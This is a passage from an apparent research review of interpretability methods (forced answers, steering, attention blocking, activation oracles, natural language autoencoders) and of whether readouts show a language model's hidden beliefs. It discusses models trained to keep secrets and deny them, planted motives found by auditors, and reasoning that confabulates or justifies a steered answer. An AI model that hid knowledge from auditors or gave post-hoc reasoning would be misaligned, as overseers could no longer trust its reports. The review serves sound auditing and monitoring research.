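| Steering towards high or low confidence | Shifts the rating; peaks at layers 21–25 | Shifts the rating; peaks at layers 30–35 |
| Patching, after averaging out the answer | Partial recovery; peaks at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery; rises after layer 30 |
| Noising | Partial disruption; peaks at layer 25 | Partial disruption; rises after layer 30 |
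| Swapping with a question of opposite confidence | Rating moves towards the other question's; peaks at layer 26 | Same, at later layers |

The model has 62 layers, so both sets of effects occur around the middle of the network. The same interventions on the token just after the line break had no effect. The order of the layers fits retrieval, in which the model forms an evaluation at the line break and retrieves it at the colon several layers later.

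The patching experiment measured how much of the rating one position could restore. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which sent confident ratings down to the lowest class. They then put back the original activation at a single position and layer and calculated

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted).

Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, a rating that fell from 0.90 to 0.05 under corruption would rise to about 0.26 after patching. Kumaran and colleagues expected only a partial effect, since they restored one position at one layer while the damage still spread through the others. They describe cached retrieval as the dominant route in the settings they studied, but not necessarily the only one.

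The swap is the best evidence that the line break holds something about confidence in particular. Any activation from another question will disturb the model, so the researchers compared donors whose confidence level matched the recipient's with donors whose level was the opposite. Opposite donors moved the rating in the expected direction by more than this general disturbance. But the swap could instead be transferring an ingredient of the rating, such as how familiar the answer is, which the model turns into a rating only when asked. In the multiplication example, that would be like mistaking a stored 68 for a stored 408.

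The researchers blocked attention between tokens to trace how information from the answer reached the rating. In the short version of the prompt, the colon's attention to the line break mattered most at layers 30–36, and the line break's attention to the answer mattered at layers 22–28. In the long version, blocking only the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, but blocking every later token from attending to it changed about 20% of ratings. Blocking all later tokens from attending to any of the answer changed 70% of ratings, and allowing only the line break to attend to the answer reduced this to 40%. The line break can therefore pass on much, but not all, of the information used for the rating.

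These experiments do not rule out computation on request. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they do, because blocking the colon from reading the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. But the tokens of the request could still read the question and answer, do some of the evaluating and pass the result to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues also advise caution about null results from blocking, since information may have moved before the block took effect. The effects at the line break, which comes before the request, are better evidence for caching.

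They repeated part of the study on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping at the line break worked as before, but noising the line break had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout the reasoning, increasing towards the end, so the model probably had other copies of that information. A forced answer also follows written-out reasoning, so removing a stored answer from one position might also have no effect.

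Steering Gemma at the token just before the answer did not affect its confidence rating, so the model seems to form its confidence only after it has an answer. Cached confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model interrupted in the middle of a problem has stored an answer.

### Sums answered without reasoning

Shalev Merin ran the closest equivalent experiment for answers, using the two-step sums from Kudo and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without writing any steps. The experiment tested whether the model works out the intermediate value b when it reads b's equation and then carries it forward to the answer.

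The test used pairs of problems with the same answer but different intermediate values. For example:

- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so b is 4 and a is 6.
- a = 3 + b, b = 2 + 1, so b is 3 and a is 6.

Five tokens separate b's equation from the point where the model answers. Suppose we replace the activations at those tokens in the first problem with those from the second. If these activations carry b to the answer, the model should compute 2 + 3 and print 5, which is not the answer to either problem. Shalev Merin made this replacement at every layer in two sets of 1,000 pairs, and the predicted answer appeared in 0.3% and 0.2% of them. When the activations were instead replaced at the number that differed within b's equation, it appeared in 90% and 88%. The model evidently went back to the original numbers instead of using a value of b stored after the equation.

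This version of the test can't detect a finished answer carried through the five tokens, because both problems have the same answer. With pairs whose answers differed, the replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, which works much like an answer cue. Some information that helps determine the answer may therefore be present slightly early, but in most cases the model computed the answer just before giving it. The original numbers still affected the answer until layer 23 of 28.

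Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *All for One* by restricting which tokens could exchange information and at which layers. They found that models can do mental arithmetic accurately when all the meaningful computation happens late in the network and only at the last token. Both studies are consistent with the model computing its answer when asked for it, but they used short problems with nothing written between the question and the answer. A model may store more when there are tokens in between, as the KV-cache transplants over filler tokens suggested.

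Giving a model extra room to compute doesn't guarantee that it will use it. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per conversational turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A model could solve this by updating a running count at each turn. When the models answered without reasoning, the probabilities they gave the right answer scored slightly worse on average than an uninformed guess on most versions of the task, and their answers depended mainly on the last few letters. When they reasoned first, they went back over the sequence and counted in writing, and every letter had nearly equal weight. Xue and colleagues infer that the reasoning builds a count that didn't exist before. They didn't intervene on the activations, though, so the models may have stored a count that their direct answers couldn't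 use.

### Steering before the reasoning begins

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* makes the strongest case that models settle on an answer before they reason. The researchers tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They then subtracted the average activation for questions the model later answered "no" from the average for those it answered "yes", and used the resulting direction to predict the model's answers to new questions.

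They also took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis and "So the best answer is:", which makes this a forced-answer test. In a second version, they edited the reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning falsified |
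|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

Prediction worked best where reasoning added little. On logical deduction, the AUROC for the other four models was only 0.69 to 0.78, which suggests that much of the answer formed during the reasoning. Falsified reasoning easily overrode even predictable answers. On anachronisms, Gemma hardly needed its reasoning but still followed the falsified version 70% of the time.

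The sports results show that a forced answer can miss information the model already has. Gemma's activations predicted its eventual answer well, but forcing an answer changed it in 52% of cases, which is no better than chance. The ellipsis format seems to have been the problem, because Gemma got 77.8% of all the sports questions right when the researchers instead prompted it for an immediate answer using examples answered without reasoning. The 52% change rate was unusual, since forcing changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

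Next, the researchers tried to change the model's correct answers by steering its activations towards the wrong answer at every token after the prompt. In every combination of model and task, this was more effective than an equally strong push in a random perpendicular direction. The gap was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Random pushes also changed many answers, and their effect levelled off at around 50%, as it would if the model were guessing.

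The written reasoning then went wrong in two notable ways. In "confabulation", the model invented a false premise to support the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In "non-entailment", it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. For example, one model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than the other two vehicles, then accepted the statement that it was the newest.

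The researchers argue that confabulation shows the model could still reason, because the model produced false premises that fitted the answer. They also argue that non-entailment shows the answer did not come from the written reasoning. But in a sample of 200 steered responses, another language model classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. This last group, more than half the sample, looks more like a general breakdown, and such responses became more common as the steering grew stronger.

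Steering can also produce an answer that the model had not already formed. The steering direction may represent a general concept such as "implausible", and the researchers found some evidence of this with the logit lens. Adding that concept at every token would change how the model processes the facts and which answer it prints, whether or not it had reached a conclusion before reasoning. The researchers also steered the tokens where the model states its answer, so an answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning (non-entailment) could result from steering the final word directly. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited an earlier commitment.

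A better test would replace the activation only at the colon before the reasoning with one recorded on a question with the opposite answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did for confidence. If the model then reasoned to that opposite answer, the activation at the colon must have influenced the outcome. Even then, the activation might contain only an initial guess that shaped the reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar pattern in reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. A linear probe could predict the decision before the reasoning, sometimes before its first token. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. Here too, steering may have installed an answer rather than changed a stored one. Still, an early decision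 is more plausible here than in mathematics, because forced answers about tool choice hardly ever changed during reasoning in the trajectory experiments.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that steering gpt-oss-20b, also a reasoning model, changed a negligible number of answers compared with the random baseline. This was true even for anachronisms, where the direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. The model may rely more on its written reasoning, or this kind of steering may not work on it.

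### Transplanted reasoning

Researchers can also exchange the reasoning itself. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each turn, the model received the grid, reasoned and chose one of four directions. The researchers forced it to choose at points throughout its reasoning.

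They then combined the prompt from one decision, A, with part of the reasoning from another decision, B, in which the model had moved in a different direction. They tested 396 mismatched pairs, cutting off B's reasoning at about 10%, 50% and 90% of its length. When forced to choose, the model gave B's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, and A's move 0.13 to 0.17. At the latest cut, B's move was the top choice in 68.9% of mismatched pairs. When the prompt and reasoning came from the same decision, the top choice matched that decision's move in 98.5% of cases.

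This result counts against the idea that forced answers mainly report something the model stored while reading the prompt, as do Carlon and colleagues' swaps of reasoning between questions. It also counts against the idea that the model works out a new answer from the prompt, which should favour A's move too. The prompt still had some influence, or the mismatched pairs would have come closer to 98.5%.

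Several explanations remain. The model may complete B's calculation after the cue, or it may form an estimate while reading B's reasoning and then retrieve it. It could also solve B's problem from scratch, because reasoning about a grid often restates where everything is. At late cuts, the text may already contain the move. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a completed chain tend to read the answer from its text instead of following the steps again. The transplant therefore shows where the forced answer gets its information, but not whether the model had finished the answer before the cue.

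The transplant pairs may have come from unusually easy decisions, or from ones where the reasoning pointed to a move early. B's move already had a probability of about 0.60 or more at the 10% cut, while in ordinary runs the eventual move averaged only 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning.

A single sentence could also redirect a forced choice. Okcu and colleagues added a remark that the model should double-check and that its second choice was the correct move. The forced choice always switched to the suggested move when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence of similar form changed only 9.6% of choices. But Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by the researchers had almost no effect when the model could continue reasoning. Although the tasks differ, this suggests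 that the latest text influences a forced answer more than it influences the model's own continuation.

Editing activations had much less effect than editing text. Okcu and colleagues edited activations at the last twelve tokens before the cue, where a classifier could tell fairly well how decided the model was. Steering those tokens towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing their whole state with a donor's at the best layer tested produced the donor's move in 20.8%. These results don't show that the information there is unused, because the edits left the rest of the prefix and the other layers intact. The researchers also had no steering direction known to work in this model, so they couldn't check whether the method could succeed.

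### Blocking a forced answer's access to the text

Attention blocking could distinguish between the explanations that transplants leave open. A researcher would let the model read the question and write its prefix normally, then add the cue and block attention from the cue to selected parts of the earlier text. This would change what information reaches the cue without changing anything the model had stored before it.

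No published study seems to have run this test on forced answers after partial written reasoning, though several have done something similar. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested models that reason in vectors instead of words. When the answer token was blocked from attending to those vectors and the markers around them, only 3.8% of previously correct answers stayed correct, so the answer depended on what the model had stored there. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes attention to one written step at a time and measures the effect on later text. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) examines which parts of the reasoning the answer attends to, but attention alone doesn't show that the answer depended on them.

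The block has to cover every token of the cue and of the answer, at every layer. When *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked only the final token of a prompt from reading the question, the accuracy of a model that answers questions about images fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The tokens between the question and the answer could still read the question and pass on its content.

For a model stopped at "17 × 20 = 340", the three routes to 408 predict different results:

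| What the cue can't read | Retrieval | Completion | Solving anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 408, if the prefix also holds the answer | 408 only if the prefix carries the missing 4 or 68 | Wrong, unless the prefix carries both 17 and 24 |
| The prefix | 408, if the question's tokens hold the answer | Wrong, unless the model can start again | 408 |
| Everything except one suspected storage position | 408 | Wrong, unless that position holds all the parts | Wrong, unless it holds both numbers |
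| Only the suspected position | Wrong, unless there are other copies | Wrong if it held a needed part | 408 |

The exceptions matter because text after the question can carry copies of its numbers. An experiment could address this by letting the cue attend to the prefix only in the last few layers. If the model has already computed 408, it should need little further processing to output it, whereas a calculation with several dependent steps should need more layers than remain. The test wouldn't work on very easy problems, since Shalev Merin's results suggest that Qwen2.5-7B can finish a single-digit sum in about its last five layers.

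The experiment would also need cases where the source of the answer is known. If the prefix already says "the answer is 408", blocking the question should leave the forced answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the block has damaged the model or hidden what the cue refers to. If the prefix contains only irrelevant text, blocking the question should make the model fail. As a control, the researcher should also block the same number of unimportant tokens. The researcher should examine wrong answers as well as right ones, because an unusual wrong answer that stays the same when the question is blocked is unlikely to be a fresh solution.

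The Magistral results suggest blocking groups of positions as well as single ones, because a reasoning model may keep several copies of the same information. If blocking any single position has no effect, the answer could still be stored in several places. A positive result would be easier to interpret. If blocking one line break in the prefix changed 408 to something else, and blocking other tokens did not, the computation at the cue must have used information from that line break. Swapping that information with the information from another problem could then help show whether it was the finished 408 or only the 68 needed to complete it.

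## Elicitation from models whose hidden knowledge is known

Researchers usually can't check whether a forced answer matches the model's belief when it was interrupted, because they don't know what that belief was. They can get around this by teaching a model a particular fact and training it never to state it. Since they chose the fact, they can score any readout by how often it recovers it.

### Three secrets and an auditor

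Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeper:

- The Taboo models, built on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never say it. The word appears nowhere in their prompts or training data, so they had to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints.
- The User Gender models, also built on Gemma 2 9B, give advice that suits a woman (or a man) but deny knowing the user's gender.
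- The Side Constraint model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It obeys the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it.

The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, each model did about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt.

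They then gave a smaller language model, the auditor, one exchange in which a user had tried to get the secret, and the output of one readout. Some readouts used the logit lens, and others used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features that researchers can describe in words. The simplest method supplied the opening of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model finish it, much as an answer cue does. A variant supplied the opening of the user's next message, in case the secrecy training affected only what the model said as the assistant.

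| What the auditor received | Taboo | Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Logit lens tokens | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1% | 26% | 87% |
| Supplied opening, assistant's reply | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| Supplied opening, user's message | 7% | 97% | 98% |

The Side Constraint scores measure how close the best of five guesses came to the real instruction. Guessing gives 50% on User Gender.

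For two of the three secrets, a cue makes the model give the true answer almost every time, despite its training to refuse. On Taboo the same cue nearly always fails, although the model plainly has the word, since it uses it to write hints. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed one English word, and the openings worked better when they asked for the word in another language. A wrong forced answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the right one, as with the differently worded cues on maths problems.

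The lens failed on Taboo for a different reason. A lens can detect a fact the model knows only while the model is representing it, and a model can refuse a direct request without representing the secret word. When the user asked for a hint instead, the model had to use the word to produce one, and lens tokens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%. Tokens taken in the same way from the original Gemma, which had no secret, lowered it to 19%.

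Results from supplied openings don't show whether the model was representing the secret before it was given the opening. The Taboo and User Gender secrets are in the weights, and an opening could prompt the model to recall them. The Side Constraint secret is encoded in the prompt, and an opening could prompt the model to decode it. The scores do show that the answers are true, which matters a great deal to an auditor.

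Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to read. In an earlier draft of the study, the Taboo models' training included no unrelated conversation, so the secret left traces throughout the activations and internal readouts did far better than they should have. The later models were trained on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes it a general requirement that secrets not be trivial to extract, because success would then reflect a weak model more than a strong method. It also calls for evidence that the model has kept the knowledge, since training a model to withhold something may erase it. *AuditBench* (2026), which covers a wider range of hidden behaviours, also trains its models not to confess when asked.

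### Models that put activations into words

A lens produces single tokens, but a second language model can describe an activation in sentences. Patchscopes does this without training, by inserting the activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and having the second model, often a copy of the model under study, continue it. LatentQA instead trains the second model to answer questions about activations. For example, if a hidden instruction tells the model under study to talk like a pirate, the question might be what tone the assistant will take.

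Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions and had the second model, which they call an oracle, predict the words just before or after an activation. At a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, they add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers. For example, if h has length 10 and v has length 200, the scaling shrinks v to length 10.

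The oracles never saw activations from a secret-keeping model during training. On Taboo, the best one named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal readout. On Side Constraint, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It guessed wrong very often because nothing in its training taught it to express doubt. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that answers were more reliable when repeated samples agreed. On Taboo, 46.6% of answers were right overall, compared with 94.3% when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened for only 19.4% of items.

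A newer method avoids the need for questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model, V, to describe an activation in words and another, R, to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

A low value shows that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, but not that the description is true. Suppose V always writes "400" when the activation represents 408, and "408" when it represents 400. R can learn the swap and rebuild both activations perfectly from false descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection in general terms.

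*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that supports this. The researchers began training one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary descriptions and another with deliberately false ones. By the end of training, the first explained 70% of the variation in the activations and the second 68%, but a language model judged 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims implausible. Few of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible either, and their share fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible.

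Tests that measure something other than reconstruction are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a planted motive identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. The original description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They rewrote it to be about a mouse, had R turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description contained at least some information that the model used.

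### Reading the activations or answering the question

The question about forced answers also arises when one model describes another's activations. Suppose a target model has just read "17 × 24", and a describing model is given its activations and reports 408. The target may have computed 408, or the describing model may have recovered the two numbers from the activations and multiplied them itself.

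Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such models report anything that the text alone wouldn't reveal. They began with questions from earlier evaluations, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the input. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, a LatentQA-trained reader averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the input text and the question also scored 64%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy scored higher than both methods.

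This shows that the questions can be answered without the target's activations, though a reader might still use them. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method did about as well as the LatentQA reader on most of the questions. A reader could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

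To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts about invented people with invented attributes, which the reader had never seen. The target learned the facts, but both methods scored zero on all six attributes. They then trained only the reader on the facts. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 50% across methods and attributes, although a faithful reader should have failed because the target knew nothing about these people. Some of this accuracy may be guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the reader knew those values from its own training, so it was not reporting the target's knowledge.

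Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, kept the text the same and changed what came before it. They gave Qwen3 32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and picked neutral phrases that occurred in its reasoning on both kinds. They then gave an oracle the activations at those phrases and asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. In another test, they changed how the model verified that 17 × 23 = 391, from using an algebraic identity to checking the last digit. The oracle's description changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it was reading.

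Planted secrets are the best answer to this objection, because a reader can't supply a fact it has never learned. Karvonen and colleagues also used invented people with randomly assigned ordinary attributes, and gave the target only a name. Their oracles recovered about 14% of the attributes in open-weight models, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. Together with the Taboo results, this is evidence that the oracles read some information from the targets. But the targets answered more than 80% of such questions when asked openly, so the oracles missed most of what the targets could state.

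A description of a model's activations sometimes contains information that a direct question doesn't bring out. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essayist's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations may have represented these traits in a form Qwen couldn't readily report. The model that wrote the descriptions may also have become better at inferring the traits during its training. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a better reader can find clues there.

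What an oracle recovers also depends on the model it is built on. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built on a secret-keeping model rarely recovers that model's own secret word. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports the same for planted quirks. An oracle may therefore miss knowledge that the target model has.

### A diamond and a camera

The general form of this difficulty is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report of the same name by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. They imagine an AI system that predicts what will happen in a vault containing a diamond. People see only the camera picture, but the system's internal state may contain more information, including whether someone has tampered with the camera. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses this internal state to answer questions.

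Training could produce a reporter that translates the system's knowledge, or one that computes what a person would conclude from the picture and outputs that instead.

| What happened | Camera picture | Human conclusion | Translating reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief took it | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
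| A thief took it and played a recording | Diamond | Still there | Gone | Still there |

While the camera works, the reporters give the same answers, so no number of correct answers can distinguish them. When the thief plays a recording, human judges who trust the picture mark the true answer wrong, so training on their judgements would favour the reporter that imitates the judges.

A test of a readout needs cases where reporting and inferring give different answers and the researcher knows the truth. Questions about currencies fail this requirement because the input text is enough to answer them. A forced answer of 408 also fails because retrieval and fresh computation both produce it. Planted secrets meet the requirement when the text contains no clues to them.

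### From planted facts to unfinished solutions

Even a readout that passes such a test on planted facts may fail on reasoning in progress. Training puts "gold" in the weights, where it remains available in every conversation, so a researcher can try many prompts until one brings it out. But a model stopped at "17 × 20 = 340" may have 68 or 408 only in the cache for that text, perhaps at a single token, or may not have either number. Generating the next sentence could also change what the cache contains.

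Side Constraint comes closest to the case of a model in the middle of a calculation, because its secret differs from prompt to prompt. But the prompt already contains the whole instruction in coded form. The model has to decode that instruction, whereas a model in the middle of a calculation has to produce a value that appears nowhere in the text.

Oracles have done badly in the tests that used calculations. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3 arithmetic problems to solve without written reasoning and asked an oracle to predict the answer from the activations. The oracle offered "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. They note that the correct number might still have ranked high among the oracle's predictions, but they didn't check.

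Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, ran a more detailed test on competition maths problems that models had to answer at once. They applied a natural language autoencoder to Gemma 3 27B at the last position before the answer. These are the results for the 123 easiest problems:

| What the description contained | Gemma right (45 problems) | Gemma wrong (78 problems) |
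|---|---|---|
| Gemma's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% |
| Something resembling a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

If the descriptions reported Gemma's own calculations, we might expect them to include its mistaken ones too. However, many wrong answers may have been guesses made without any calculation. The descriptions also came from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, where Gemma's output may not yet have been settled.

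The autoencoders were also too imprecise to track the numbers in a problem. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price of a can of soup in a single question, which changed how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three target models, the average activation across the variants gave a smaller error than the autoencoder's reconstruction. Gemma's autoencoder captured some of the differences, but a method with errors this large can't reliably distinguish a stored 408 from a 398.

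An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave the clearest sign of a reader solving the problem itself. Given activations from the problem text, it could reliably write a convincing solution with the right answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle had apparently recovered the question and solved it, so its solution was little evidence of what Qwen had computed.

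A closer test would train a model to derive a new value partway through each prompt and use it later without ever stating it. The researcher would know the value and the earliest token at which the model could have computed it. If a readout recovered the value before the model was asked for it, on problems the reader couldn't solve from the text, it would have detected the kind of knowledge that a forced answer is supposed to reveal.

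## When a readout counts as a belief

Even if a readout recovered 408 before anyone asked for it, we still would not know whether the model believed that 17 × 24 is 408. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires, and on some accounts a model can believe an answer it has not stored.

### Believing and being ready to believe

Most adults believe that 7 + 5 = 12, even while they are asleep. They have probably never considered whether 743 + 512 is more than 1,000, but they would say yes as soon as anyone asked. The philosopher Robert Audi (1994) distinguishes these two states in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. A person would answer both questions quickly and correctly, but the first question only brings to mind a belief they already have, while the second makes them form a belief they were previously only disposed to form.

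A forced answer is like the reply about 7 + 5 on the stored-estimate reading, and like the reply about 743 + 512 on the fresh-computation reading. Unlike Audi, Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, count any information "available to mind for endorsement" as a belief, including sums a person has never thought about.

Rose and Schaffer's main example is itself a forced answer. Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. When the teacher announces that one minute remains, she panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", which feels to her like a guess. Rose and Schaffer argue that Kate believed it all along, because the date was still in her memory and guided her answer. They say panic only masked the belief, just as careful packaging can stop a fragile glass from breaking when it is hit. If they are right, a hesitant or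 even wrong answer under pressure doesn't show that a belief is missing. But their verdict relies on knowing that Kate had studied, and researchers who interrupt a model in the middle of a problem usually have no such history.

### What different accounts require

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind accept the core of the representational account. On this account, a person believes something when they have a representation with that content and can use it in reasoning and planning. But people can't store a separate representation for everything they believe. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Many representationalists therefore distinguish explicit beliefs, which the mind represents, from implicit ones, which it doesn't. On one proposal, a person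 implicitly believes whatever they can quickly derive from their explicit beliefs.

Swiftness is a matter of degree, so this proposal gives no sharp boundary, in people or in models, between an implicit belief and a conclusion not yet drawn. If the cache contains 340 and 68, the model needs only one addition to reach 408, which might be swift enough for 408 to count as an implicit belief. A solution that takes another 2,000 tokens of reasoning surely doesn't count.

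Dispositional accounts focus on what a believer would do. On these accounts, a person believes that it is raining if they would agree that it is, rely on it in their plans and be surprised to find the street dry. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold the related view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief helps to predict the system's behaviour. Internal processes matter only because they produce the pattern of behaviour. A model that reliably answered 408 whenever asked could therefore believe that answer, even if it redid the multiplication each time.

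| Account | Model retrieves 408 | Model adds 340 and 68 after the cue | Model multiplies 17 × 24 anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi's distinction | Already believes it | Disposed to believe it | Disposed to believe it |
| Representational, explicit beliefs only | Believes it, if the representation has the right role | Doesn't yet believe it | Doesn't yet believe it |
| Representational, with implicit beliefs | Believes it, on the same condition | May believe it | Depends on what counts as swift |
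| Dispositional or interpretationist | Believes it, if its other behaviour fits | Same | Same |

The two readings of forced answers therefore conflict about belief only on some accounts of belief. On a dispositional account, the model could have believed 408 even if forcing the answer triggered new computation. The readings still conflict about the mechanism on every account, and safety monitoring depends on the mechanism.

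A dispositional account also requires more than one forced answer, because agreeing when asked is only part of the pattern of behaviour that makes up a belief. If a model prints 408 after a cue but would order stock for 340 items, its behaviour doesn't clearly fit either belief.

### Four conditions and how to test them

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work on it. Betting, for example, fails because a model can't collect winnings. They also doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. Since a forced answer is behaviour, the conditions can only test whether forced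 answers look as they would if they reported a belief-like representation.

Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right on questions where we have reason to expect true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter would start with talk about whether it is raining rather than about quantum computing. We could test forced answers in a similar way, using prefixes that contain everything needed for the answer without stating it, such as one that gives 340 and 68 but not their sum. A model that gets these wrong either has no belief about the answer or isn't reporting it.

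They also suggest testing calibration with questions that nobody could answer, such as whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. This would be a useful check because forcing an answer always produces one. If the probabilities after the cue strongly favoured "even", confident forced answers to other questions would be weaker evidence of belief. However, accuracy can't show whether a forced answer reveals a current belief or triggers new computation.

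A coherent representation gives the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and its answers are consistent with the logical relations between statements. The simplest test is whether different cues produce the same answer, which Qwen3-32B failed on many problems in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*. Researchers could also put related questions to separate copies of the same prefix, so that no reply influences another. Suppose the forced distribution is 0.35 for 408, 0.60 for 340 and 0.05 for 398. A coherent model should then give "yes" a probability of 0.35 when asked whether the result is above 400. If it gives 0.80, the two questions have not measured a single set of beliefs.

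Shared mistakes would be the most informative, as in comparisons with free continuation. For example, a model might give an incorrect forced answer of 398, then answer 199 when asked for half the result.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. For forced answers, that means choosing a cue on one kind of problem and testing it unchanged on others. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this condition as pragmatic. A model might track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use a method that worked on arithmetic to find out what it believed about history. They cite weak evidence that this happens from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction in activation space separating true from false statements can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

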